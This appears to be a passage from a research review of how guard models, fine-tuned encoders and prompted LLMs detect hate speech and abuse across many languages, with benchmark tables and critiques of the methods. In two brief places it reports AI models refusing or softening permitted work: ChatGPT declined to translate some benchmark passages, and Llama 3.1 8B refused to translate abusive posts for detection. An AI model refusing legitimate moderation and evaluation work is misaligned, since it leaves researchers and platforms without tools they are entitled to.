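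The classifier's results give some support to this explanation. It is the weaker system almost everywhere, but its AUC of 0.64 in romanised Hindi was its best result and higher than those of all three guard models. This may be because XLM-R's pretraining data included romanised Hindi. Running the same Hindi sentences in their native script and the Arabic ones in the standard written language would be a better check, but this test did not include those versions.

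The next table shows the share of harmless sentences that each system flagged and the share of hateful sentences that it missed.

| System | English: flagged | English: missed | Arabic: flagged | Arabic: missed | Hindi: flagged | Hindi: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
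| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the implicit hate in English and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. It also missed more than the smaller model in Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic, this was partly because it flagged fewer sentences overall, including far fewer harmless ones.

### How a badly served language can look well treated

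Qwen3Guard 8B flags 19.9% of harmless sentences in romanised Hindi, the lowest rate among the eleven languages. Its rate for Arabic, 28.7%, is about as high as its rate for English. A regulator who looked only at these rates might reasonably conclude that the model serves Hindi speakers well.

In romanised Hindi, the model flagged 22.9% of the hateful sentences and 19.9% of the harmless ones, so whether a sentence was hateful made almost no difference. Its false positive rate was low because it flagged few sentences of either kind. PolyGuard and the small Qwen3Guard also had their lowest false positive rates and highest miss rates in romanised Hindi.

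Changing the threshold wouldn't help much in Hindi. PolyGuard flags far more Hindi sentences than Qwen3Guard does, and catches 60% of the hateful ones, but it also flags 56.7% of the harmless ones. In English, where PolyGuard's AUC is 0.87, a higher threshold would probably avoid many of its wrongful flags while still catching most of the hate.

The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 is lenient in French and harsh in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would even out the errors between languages but still leave a great many, because the classifier's AUCs were only 0.52–0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

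The differences between languages in missed hate are much too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap between the best and worst languages was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, the gap was still 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected by chance. The chance figures are high because each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate.

The evidence about wrongful flags is weaker. PolyGuard's false positive rates differed by 12.3 points across the eleven languages, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6. Sabadin and colleagues present PolyGuard as failing Arabic speakers both by flagging more harmless sentences than in any other language and by missing more hate than in any language but Hindi, but there is good evidence only for the missed hate.

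The test has other limits. People wrote all the sentences for testing, so models that do well on them may not do well on real posts. The suites have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the sentences in training, which would inflate their scores. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the usual sense, and models might do worse in Swahili or Tamil. The test also included no frontier models, the most advanced that AI companies offer.

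The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin runs it and Kingston advises it. The paper argues that moderation should look at behaviour instead of vocabulary, which is also the company's approach. The researchers released their code and the result for every sentence, so others can check the measurements. Their further idea, that systems built around behaviour would treat languages more equally, is untested.

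### Stronger models in Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 and a version of Google's Gemini. Its own test suite covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It also used an earlier suite made for Singapore, which covers Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole.

The researchers began with 655 English templates from HateCheck. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, two language models proposed translations, and two human translators per language picked one, edited it or wrote their own. For Indonesian, a fine-tuned model drafted the translations and two native speakers corrected them line by line. Three native speakers then checked a large sample of the finished sentences, and the researchers kept only the ones on which all three agreed, about 13,600 in total.

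The table gives F1 scores for three of the twelve models. Llama 8B and Gemma are open models from Meta and Google, and the fourth column shows Gemma after the researchers fine-tuned it on labelled social media posts.

| Language | Llama 8B | Gemma | Gemma, fine-tuned | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 65.1 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 89.0 |
| Tagalog | 59.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 69.1 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
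| Vietnamese | 72.4 | 83.1 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Malay | 66.2 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 85.9 |
| Mandarin | 61.7 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 83.3 |
| Singlish | 73.9 | 74.5 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| Tamil | 59.4 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

Of the four Southeast Asian languages in the new suite, Tagalog had the lowest average score across the twelve models, at about 67, and Vietnamese the highest, at about 78. Tagalog's difficulties seem to depend on the model, because o3 and Gemini scored lowest of the four on Thai. Pangea, whose multilingual pretraining did not include Tagalog, had one of the worst Tagalog scores, at 53.8.

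These results support the case for scale more strongly than the guard-model results do. The gap between the best and worst languages was 14.5 points for Llama 8B and 8.8 for o3. The biggest improvement from Llama to o3 was in Tamil, where Llama had done worst. A platform could probably do better still with the strongest models of late 2026, though running a large reasoning model on every post would cost far more than a small guard model.

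The translators mostly kept each sentence to one language, although Tagalog speakers often mix in English. Ng and colleagues left code-mixed tests for future work, so their suite omits much of what makes moderation in these languages difficult. The templates are also based on a public English test, so some models may have been trained on the originals.

Ng and colleagues had a language model write a second set of longer, more colloquial sentences. On these, o3's F1 fell in all four languages, to 74.8 in Tagalog. But when native speakers checked 100 of the Tagalog sentences, only 61 met the quality standard, so some of the decline may be due to bad test sentences rather than difficulty with slang.

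The models' weaknesses were the same as in the earlier English tests. They usually recognised direct threats and slurs, and did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Fine-tuning improved the scores on these condemnations in several languages, but the scores often stayed below 50%. The paper nevertheless says that recent models have made detecting hate in such short texts "a trivial matter". This seems too optimistic, because the best model's F1 in Thai is 80.

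Fine-tuning raised some scores and lowered others. The researchers used up to 5,000 labelled posts from each of nine datasets, about 44,000 in total. Sealion, a model built for the region, improved by almost 16 points in Tagalog. Gemma had been well behind o3 in Thai, Vietnamese and Singlish but overtook it in all three. However, Gemma lost 12 points in Mandarin, and another model, Ministral, lost 10 in Indonesian.

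Ng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. Fewer than a third of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, and the Mandarin test includes disguised spellings that the training posts may lack. A platform can't assume that a few thousand locally labelled posts will help, so it has to test the result in each language.

Some systems fail far more completely. Mustafa and Wu cite results from RabakBench, another Singaporean test, in which WildGuard's F1 was 78.9% on Singlish and 2.3% on Tamil. Amazon's commercial filter, Bedrock Guardrails, scored 66.5% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. WildGuard's result is not very surprising, since its developers had evaluated it only in English. Still, these scores show that a system can do well in one of a country's languages and fail almost completely in another.

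### Subtler harm in 28 languages

Hate speech tests mostly require a yes-or-no answer, but *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) had models rate text for eight kinds of harm, including violence, insults, bias and microaggressions (small slights that are often indirect). Paid native speakers rewrote 1,000 English prompts from Reddit in 27 other languages, replacing American references where local ones worked better.

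They also collected 50–100 new prompts for each language except English. These had to be potentially offensive to a native speaker, hard to translate into English, and free of swearing and other explicit abuse. In Thailand, for example, even a bland question about a monarch's role can lead to an answer that offends people.

A list of toxic words caught about 24% of the prompts on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. It did about 8 points worse on the locally written prompts than on the rewritten ones. This is only weak evidence that English-based methods miss local abuse, because the instructions had ruled out the words such a list would contain.

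In May 2024 the researchers tested ten language models, and GPT-4 Turbo performed best. The models were fairly good at spotting violence, sexual content and insults, but poor at spotting bias and microaggressions. They tended to treat sentences as either harmless or blatantly harmful, and missed those that are harmful only in context.

Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, agreed with the human label more often than any other language model. But it ranked near the bottom on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and gives no credit for always choosing the most common rating. Llama Guard wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless text, while a small Gemma model flagged about 40% of it.

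All ten models are now old, so the scores matter less than the design. The collection separates rewritten English prompts from locally written ones, so it is well suited to testing whether models really handle translated abuse better than local abuse. Researchers would still need to match the two sets for explicitness, or they might mistake the effect of missing swear words for an effect of culture.

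### What the tests leave out

Translating an English test is much cheaper than writing a new one. *RTP-LX* paid its writers $19–54 an hour, according to Mustafa and Wu, and a native-language project covering 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions. But translation can distort what a safety test is supposed to measure. *SafetyBench*, a Chinese and English test, found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and toned down others. In *LinguaSafe*, 71% of the initial Bengali translations contained errors, and a process involving language models and human editors cut that to 12%.

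Mustafa and Wu scored the 27 safety benchmarks in their review on how well each represents the languages it covers. Eighteen did not account for dialect or code-mixing. Only five systematically measured how often a system rejects harmless text, and seven did not address this at all. The scores involve a fair amount of judgement. When Wu independently rescored a sample, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one point on a three-point scale.

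One of those five benchmarks shows why a test should include harmless requests as well as attacks. It tested a chatbot defence that blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks are worded unusually. The defence would have looked excellent in a test containing only attacks, but it blocked 87.1% of harmless requests in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless code-mixed requests.

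*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds in October 2026. The benchmarks contained 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of the datasets' individual language versions, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted. Forty-eight of the languages appeared in only one dataset, so the audited benchmarks offer no second test for checking results in those languages.

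Even when a test is translated well, a model that saw the English version during training may do well on the translations without being good at the other languages. The usual checks for leaked test data look for matching words, so they can miss this.

The audit found only about 25 instances that tested safety or toxicity, nearly all in better-resourced languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues exaggerate when they call safety coverage for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent". *RTP-LX* alone covers 28 languages, so the audit must have left out a good deal of safety work, and seven of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed focus on low-resource languages. The figure for translation is more informative because it covers general tests that developers use to claim that a model works in many languages. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest share of natively written material because local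 researchers had built datasets from scratch.

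## Comparisons of pretrained and adapted models on posts labelled by native speakers

Test suites show which kinds of sentence a system gets wrong, but researchers wrote those sentences. A platform deciding whether to pay for local data needs results on real posts labelled by native speakers. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on such posts in 15 African languages. The fine-tuned models did better in most of the languages, although part of their lead probably comes from how the models were compared.

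### Collecting and labelling the tweets

The tweets date from 2012 to 2023. Twitter's search tool could filter by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team mostly searched by keyword, hashtag, account and location. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. The Swahili tweets came from three existing datasets on sentiment, misinformation and hate speech, and the team relabelled them.

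Most of the Hausa tweets found by keyword in a trial run were harmless, because the same word can mean different things in different parts of Nigeria. *Aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south. In eight languages where hateful tweets were hard to find, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, which were then labelled in full. The dataset therefore contains far more abuse than an ordinary feed.

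Three or four trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. "Hateful" meant an attack based on something like ethnicity, politics or religion. Hausa had only three annotators, so the interpretation of the word *aboki* could depend on which part of Nigeria they came from.

The team measured agreement between annotators with a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one third, because there are three labels. Kappa ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, which implies that two annotators would agree on about 64% of the Somali tweets and 87% of the Zulu ones.

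### GPT-4o against a fine-tuned encoder

The best adapted model was AfroXLMR-76L, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on African languages, including all 15 in the test. The team fine-tuned it on about 62,000 labelled tweets from all the languages together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received definitions of the three categories and at most 20 labelled examples.

GPT-4o's average macro F1 was 61.89 with no examples and 70.79 with 20, compared with 78.16 for the fine-tuned model. (The scores for individual languages average about a point higher than these figures for both models, so the gap is still seven points.) The last two columns of the table give F1 for hateful tweets alone, with 20 examples for GPT-4o.

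| Language | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Fine-tuned | Hate only: GPT-4o | Hate only: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 73.8 | 78.7 | 63.3 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| Amharic | 61.8 | 68.1 | 75.3 | 67.9 | 78.2 |
| Hausa | 56.9 | 58.3 | 82.2 | 40.8 | 72.8 |
| Igbo | 68.8 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 91.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 62.5 | 74.9 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 66.4 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
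| Nigerian Pidgin | 65.9 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 49.1 |
| Oromo | 60.0 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Somali | 63.4 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 44.9 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 73.7 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 80.5 | 88.3 |
| Tigrinya | 45.8 | 59.6 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 85.0 |
| Twi | 52.7 | 75.9 | 78.7 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Xhosa | 58.9 | 66.1 | 86.8 | 38.5 | 72.0 |
| Yoruba | 75.2 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 53.0 | 11.8 |
| Zulu | 54.5 | 71.4 | 86.8 | 67.8 | 79.6 |

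GPT-4o scored higher than this model in Algerian Arabic and Yoruba, even when given no examples, though another fine-tuned model, AfriTeVa V2, scored 79.9 in Yoruba. On hateful tweets alone, GPT-4o scored higher in five languages.

A shortage of training examples explains some of these wins. The Yoruba dataset has only 150 hateful tweets, and every test set contains at least 100 tweets of each kind, so the fine-tuned model had at most 50 hateful Yoruba tweets to learn from. Algerian Arabic seems to have had only 716 training tweets, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the small dataset is the Algerian or the Moroccan one. But the Zulu dataset had no more hateful tweets than the Yoruba one, and the fine-tuned model still recognised hateful Zulu tweets fairly well.

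Muhammad and colleagues report their main scores as macro F1, but the scores look more like averages weighted by class size. In Twi, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 91.0 for abusive tweets, 60.2 for hateful ones and 39.8 for neutral ones. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these, 63.7, but the main result for Twi is 78.7. The class results come from a single run, but a 15-point gap is too large for that to explain. Weighting by class size would hide failures on rare classes, such as missing most of the hateful tweets in Yoruba.

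*AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) also reports much lower macro F1 on this dataset. It gives an average of about 67 for AfroXLMR, a closely related model, compared with 76 in the original paper.

The main conclusion still holds when the three classes are weighted equally. The fine-tuned model scores about 74 and GPT-4o with 20 examples about 68. With this weighting, GPT-4o scores higher in Somali as well as in Algerian Arabic and Yoruba, and the two models score nearly the same in Nigerian Pidgin.

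### The advantage of familiar data

The fine-tuned model's test data resembled its training data, because both sets of tweets came from the same searches and the same group of annotators labelled them. A model can do well on such a test by learning which topics and keywords tend to go with which label.

*Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing a model on posts from the dataset it was trained on can greatly overstate how well it detects hate speech. A multilingual encoder fine-tuned on 20,000 English posts and then on 2,000 Arabic tweets had a macro F1 of 0.70 on other tweets from the same Arabic dataset, but 0.26 on the Arabic sentences of Multilingual HateCheck, where a system that never flags anything gets 0.23. The makers of the Arabic dataset had searched for words connected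 with hatred between Islamic sects, so the model had learned little about other kinds of hate.

AfriHate drew on a wider range of keywords and sources, so its models may generalise better, but it didn't test them on tweets collected any other way. The Swahili result is also a little suspicious. The fine-tuned model matched the majority label extremely well (91.2), although the kappa of 0.55 implies that two annotators would agree on only about 70% of the tweets. This may be entirely because majority labels are more consistent than individual ones, or the model may have learned to recognise which of the three older datasets a tweet came from.

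GPT-4o worked from definitions by the United Nations and a dictionary, while the annotators had detailed guidelines, so some of its errors will come from differences between the two sets of rules. A model can learn some of the annotators' habits from twenty examples and more from thousands. This makes fine-tuning useful to platforms, which have their own rules and want a model that follows them, but the benefit shrinks when users move on to new topics and insults.

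### Whether newer models have caught up

There don't seem to be any published AfriHate results for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 did fairly well on general tasks in African languages, but better in English. Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones. That is encouraging, but a model can correctly label a tweet as being about football and still misinterpret the word *aboki* in it.

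Results from other regions are mixed. In the Southeast Asian tests by Ng and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Gemma's performance above o3's in only three of eight languages. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which introduces 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, cites research in which recent models given no examples matched fine-tuned models on several hate speech benchmarks and sometimes beat them. It adds that the results depend heavily on the prompt, and that language models tend to label a post offensive when human annotators disagree about it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on randomly chosen tweets, GPT-5.1 could catch most hate only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets.

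A seven-point lead over a model from 2024 is small, and the best models of late 2026 may well have eliminated it in Kinyarwanda or Twi, where GPT-4o was already close. Catching up in Hausa and Xhosa would take a much bigger improvement, because the lead there was more than 20 points and GPT-4o's Hausa score barely changed when it received 20 examples. Rerunning AfriHate on a current model would be cheap and would resolve most of this uncertainty.

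### Gendered abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili

The most recent comparison with native-speaker labels covers gender-based abuse. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society groups in Jordan, Kenya and French-speaking West Africa. People sent in abusive posts through tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, and the researchers found more by searching X for keywords. Women from each region labelled 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, and an expert settled disagreements.

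The pretrained systems included Perspective and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI. The researchers also fine-tuned an encoder for each language on older datasets and some of the new posts, then tested it on new posts it hadn't seen. The table compares these encoders with the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Language and model | Abuse missed | Harmless posts about gender, flagged | Other harmless posts, flagged |
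|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, guard model | 37.6% | 12% | 2% |
| Arabic, fine-tuned | 20.5% | 23% | 4% |
| French, guard model | 31.8% | 54% | 3% |
| French, fine-tuned | 21.3% | 45% | 6% |
| Swahili, guard model | 61.0% | 19% | 4% |
| Swahili, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 66% | 22% |

French is the clearest success, since the fine-tuned model missed less abuse and flagged fewer harmless posts about gender. In Swahili, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.68, but of 635 posts, the fine-tuned model caught about 94 more abusive ones than the guard model and wrongly flagged about 95 more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUC, so it's hard to tell how much the model learned about Swahili abuse and how much it became more likely to flag any post.

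The difference matters because abuse made up 38% of the Swahili posts. If only one post in 100 were abusive and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 20 of the guard model's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 40 of the fine-tuned model's. A platform that deleted everything the fine-tuned model flagged would remove many posts in which Kenyan women talk about their lives.

A single encoder trained on all three languages missed even less abuse but wrongly flagged 59–79% of harmless posts about gender. In one such post, written in French, a woman complains that a man took her for "une go facile", West African slang for a promiscuous woman. She uses the phrase to mock him. The researchers suggest that multilingual pretraining loses some of each language's nuance.

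This idea has some support in South Asia. Keivan Jafari and Dey (2025) report in *Bangla Hate Speech Classification with Fine-tuned Transformer Models* that BanglaBERT, an encoder pretrained for Bangla, beat XLM-R and another multilingual encoder in a hate speech competition. Bangla has more than 230 million speakers, though, and few languages could supply enough text for a model of their own.

### What a few hundred labels add

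Labelling is the main cost of fine-tuning, and the first few hundred labels bring most of the benefit. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on between 10 and 2,000 posts in each of five languages. They drew ten random samples of each size because small samples give erratic results. They first trained some models on 20,000 English posts that annotators had written to fool hate speech detectors. The table gives macro F1 on unseen posts from the same local dataset.

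| Language | 20 local posts | 200 | 2,000 | English first, then 20 | English first, then 200 | English first, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

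The English posts help a great deal when there are 20 local ones and hardly at all when there are 2,000. The researchers summarise the diminishing returns with a simple equation, in which N is the number of local posts:

F1 = β₀ + β₁ × ln(N)

For Spanish after English training, β₁ is 0.036, so doubling the number of posts adds 0.036 × ln(2), or about 2.5 points. Going from 200 posts to 400 brings the same expected gain as going from 2,000 to 4,000, but requires a tenth as many new labels.

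The computing takes little time in comparison. Fine-tuning 120 multilingual models for one language took about seven hours on ordinary processors, or less than four minutes each. The counts in the table leave out the posts the researchers set aside for choosing settings and for testing, 2,500 in most languages. A developer who labels only 200 posts and uses them all for training will have none left to test whether the model works.

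More labelled data can also lower a model's score. On Multilingual HateCheck, the Arabic model first trained on English fell from 0.60 with 20 tweets in the target language to 0.31 with 2,000, and the Hindi model fell from 0.57 to 0.33. Both moved towards classifying everything as harmless. The Hindi dataset came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, so it was about as narrow as the Arabic one. Scores for Spanish, Portuguese and Italian hardly changed.

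Röttger and colleagues therefore advise developers to label a small batch, measure the improvement, and collect the next batch differently. They also suggest using a model to help choose the posts, as Zhang and colleagues later did. After an early batch, Zhang's team had annotators label posts that the model classified with low confidence and that differed from its training posts. This probably reduces the number of labels needed, although *ALTO* doesn't compare it with random selection.

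### A small classifier for Singapore

Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a whole encoder. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. The Singapore government uses it to screen text going into and out of its AI services. Singaporeans often mix English with Malay, Chinese and Tamil, and the researchers designed the filter to handle this.

The team began with comments from Singaporean online forums. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite some of these as questions to a chatbot, and added public English safety data. Filtering left 26,207 training texts, of which 20,333 were local comments. That is about 70% fewer than the team had used for the first LionGuard.

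Three language models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) labelled every text in place of paid annotators. They had been chosen from six models because their judgements best matched those of six people in a test.

Next, an existing OpenAI model turned each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. This model stays as it is. The only part that learns is a small network with 0.85 million parameters, compared with up to 550 million in XLM-R. From the embedding, it estimates the probability that the text is unsafe, and two further probabilities for each of six kinds of harm:

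p₁ = P(at least level 1), p₂ = P(level 2), with p₂ ≤ p₁

Level 1 might be a discriminatory remark and level 2 outright hate speech. Any post at level 2 also counts as level 1, so level 2 can never be more probable than level 1.

The small network trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. The team also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and this took 16 hours on a specialised chip. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 89.8 on Singlish, compared with 85.8 for the small network, but the two scored about the same on the team's own test set.

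On RabakBench, the Singaporean test, the final version of LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish, compared with 69.6 for the next best system, Amazon's commercial filter. LionGuard 2 also led in Malay and Chinese, with 78.4 in one and 87.8 in the other, but two tables in the paper disagree about which score belongs to which language. Random typos lowered its Singlish score by 1.5 points, compared with 12 points for OpenAI's moderation tool.

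Tamil was the exception, with LionGuard 2 scoring 66.6, behind Google's filter (73.4), Llama Guard 4 (73.0) and an updated version of the first LionGuard (69.1). Adding Tamil training texts translated by GPT-4o-mini made the results worse. After looking through the translations, the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened the abuse or missed the context.

Tan and colleagues conclude that local data matters most. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone and 81.5 for both together. However, there were several times more local comments than English texts, so quantity may account for some of the difference between the local and English results.

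The comparison with the other filters somewhat favours LionGuard 2. Its developers helped create RabakBench, which uses the same harm categories they trained LionGuard 2 on. They also tested every filter at a threshold of 0.5, which may disadvantage some of the others.

The LionGuard 2 paper doesn't compare its classifier with a prompted frontier model, and prompted models supplied the classifier's training labels, so it can't show that adaptation beats prompting. It does show that a platform can pay for a large model to label some 26,000 texts once and then use a much cheaper classifier on millions of posts. This approach works only in languages that both the labelling models and the embedding model can handle.

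The method would probably perform very unevenly across African languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) tested an embedding model from Google's Gemini family on AfriHate, and its scores ranged from 39 in Xhosa to 74 in Swahili. These scores may not be comparable with the F1 scores above, but they suggest that the method would serve Swahili speakers much better than Xhosa speakers. The fine-tuned encoder did almost as well in Xhosa as in Swahili.

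### Continued pretraining

A developer who has plenty of local text but few labels can continue pretraining a model on that text. Belay and colleagues collected 3.56 million sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages, trained AfroXLMR further on them, and fine-tuned it on AfriHate. Average macro F1 over 14 languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8.

Hausa, Somali and Swahili didn't improve at all, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. More than a third of the average gain comes from Yoruba, where the score jumped from 53.4 to 77.9. With one more round of pretraining, the Yoruba score was back at 54.8, so the jump may be an accident or a misprint. Without Yoruba, the average gain is about 3 points.

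The amount of text doesn't explain which languages gained. Igbo improved by 5 points with about 54,000 new sentences, while Hausa got slightly worse with 672,000. Perhaps the model already handled Hausa well enough. Xhosa gained 8 points from news articles alone, without any social media text.

Continued pretraining does not itself require annotators to read abuse, and developers can reuse the resulting model for other tasks. However, the model still needs labels afterwards, and finding text and checking its language takes a lot of work. A gain of 3–5 points seems worthwhile for a group of languages, but a developer with no labels should pay for those first.

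### Translating before classifying

A platform with no labelled posts in a local language can translate each post into English and use an English classifier. Researchers from Meta and two universities tested this in 17 languages in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). The best translation system beat the best classifier applied to the original text in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar local posts, but in only three of seven when one had.

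The comparison is biased towards translation because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of translator and English classifier after seeing the results. But when they used one fixed classifier for translated and original posts, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. Translation is a sensible starting point for a platform with nothing better.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and where the translations were good. A platform that translated everything could therefore improve moderation overall while widening the gap between languages. It would also have to run a translation model on every post, and it would inherit the biases of its English classifier. One classifier in the study, toxic-bert, rates African American English as more toxic than standard English.

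Some translation models refuse to translate abuse, which is a handicap in a system meant to detect it. Llama 3.1 8B did so in the Meta study. Further training on translation reduced its refusals in every language and raised AUC in 11 of 17, mostly high-resource languages.

Translating a post can also remove the abuse in it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google Translate followed by an English hate speech classifier missed 16 of 20 Swahili posts that objectified women and 10 of 13 that exposed private information or threatened to. Annotators who read a sample of the translations found that newer and more covert abuse was often lost. Even so, this system caught 47% of the Swahili abuse overall, slightly more than either guard model.

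### Putting examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting needs the least preparation, only a handful of labelled posts, which the platform can replace in minutes when a new insult appears. In AfriHate, most of the benefit came from the first five examples, which raised GPT-4o's average by 6 points, while 15 more added only 3. Open models gained more because they started lower. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 rose from 37 to 57 with five examples, but only to 59 with 20.

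The gains varied a lot between languages. Twenty examples added 23 points in Twi and 14 in Tigrinya, but almost nothing in Hausa, and the Nigerian Pidgin score fell slightly. Examples can show where annotators draw the line between abusive and hateful, but 20 tweets can't cover all the slang a model hasn't learned.

With prompting, the platform also pays for a large model to reread the instructions and examples with every post, and this costs more in languages such as Amharic because of how tokenisers split the text. Fine-tuning costs a lot at the start but little per post. A platform with little traffic in a language would probably do better with prompting, and one with heavy traffic with a small fine-tuned model or a large model that reviews only doubtful cases.

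### Languages with almost no labelled data

AfriHate covers 15 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. For most of the others, a developer who wants to avoid labelling posts has to rely on transfer from English, translation or prompting, all of which work best in languages that already have a lot of text.

The equation fitted by Röttger and colleagues roughly estimates how well models perform when trained only on English labels. The estimated macro F1 is about 0.57 in Portuguese and Italian, 0.47 in Hindi and 0.43 in Arabic. A system that never flagged anything would score about the same on the Hindi and Arabic datasets, given how much hate they contain. These estimates are extrapolations, and the English-trained models did better on the handwritten sentences of Multilingual HateCheck. But they are discouraging for most African languages, which have far less text than Hindi or Arabic.

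Labels may partly make up for missing pretraining. AfroXLMR had no pretraining on Tigrinya or Twi, yet after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled tweets it came within two points of AfroXLMR-76L, which was pretrained on both. Tigrinya shares a script with Amharic, which probably helped. AfriBERTa, which had no pretraining on Arabic script, scored only 30 in Algerian Arabic. The evidence isn't very solid, though, since Belay and colleagues report much lower scores for AfroXLMR in Tigrinya and Twi.

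Labels are hard to get too. Muhammad and colleagues found no annotators for these languages on the usual crowdsourcing sites, so they had to recruit and train their own. Harmful posts are also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier sample of 45,000 Kenyan posts contained just 17 examples of gender-based abuse. Tiplines help, but participation varied between regions, and people can report only the kinds of abuse they recognise.

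A community with money for only a few hundred labels should probably use most of them as a test set. Developers can then compare several pretrained models, translators and prompts on the same posts instead of guessing which one works. Training examples can come later, from the mistakes they find. Until then, deleting posts automatically would be reckless. Even for the languages in AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and that a native or near-native speaker should take part in the decisions.

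## Random samples of real posts: how detectors perform when hate speech is rare

The test sets for Hausa, Swahili and Twi contain a lot of abuse because researchers searched for it. Ordinary feeds contain very little, which makes detection harder. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. They took 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hate speech.

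In 2026, Tonneau and colleagues published a larger audit of the same day's tweets, with 30,000 chosen at random per language or country. This time the annotators applied Twitter's own rules, and the average share of hate speech in the eight languages was only 0.29%, presumably because those rules are narrower.

### Why most flags are wrong

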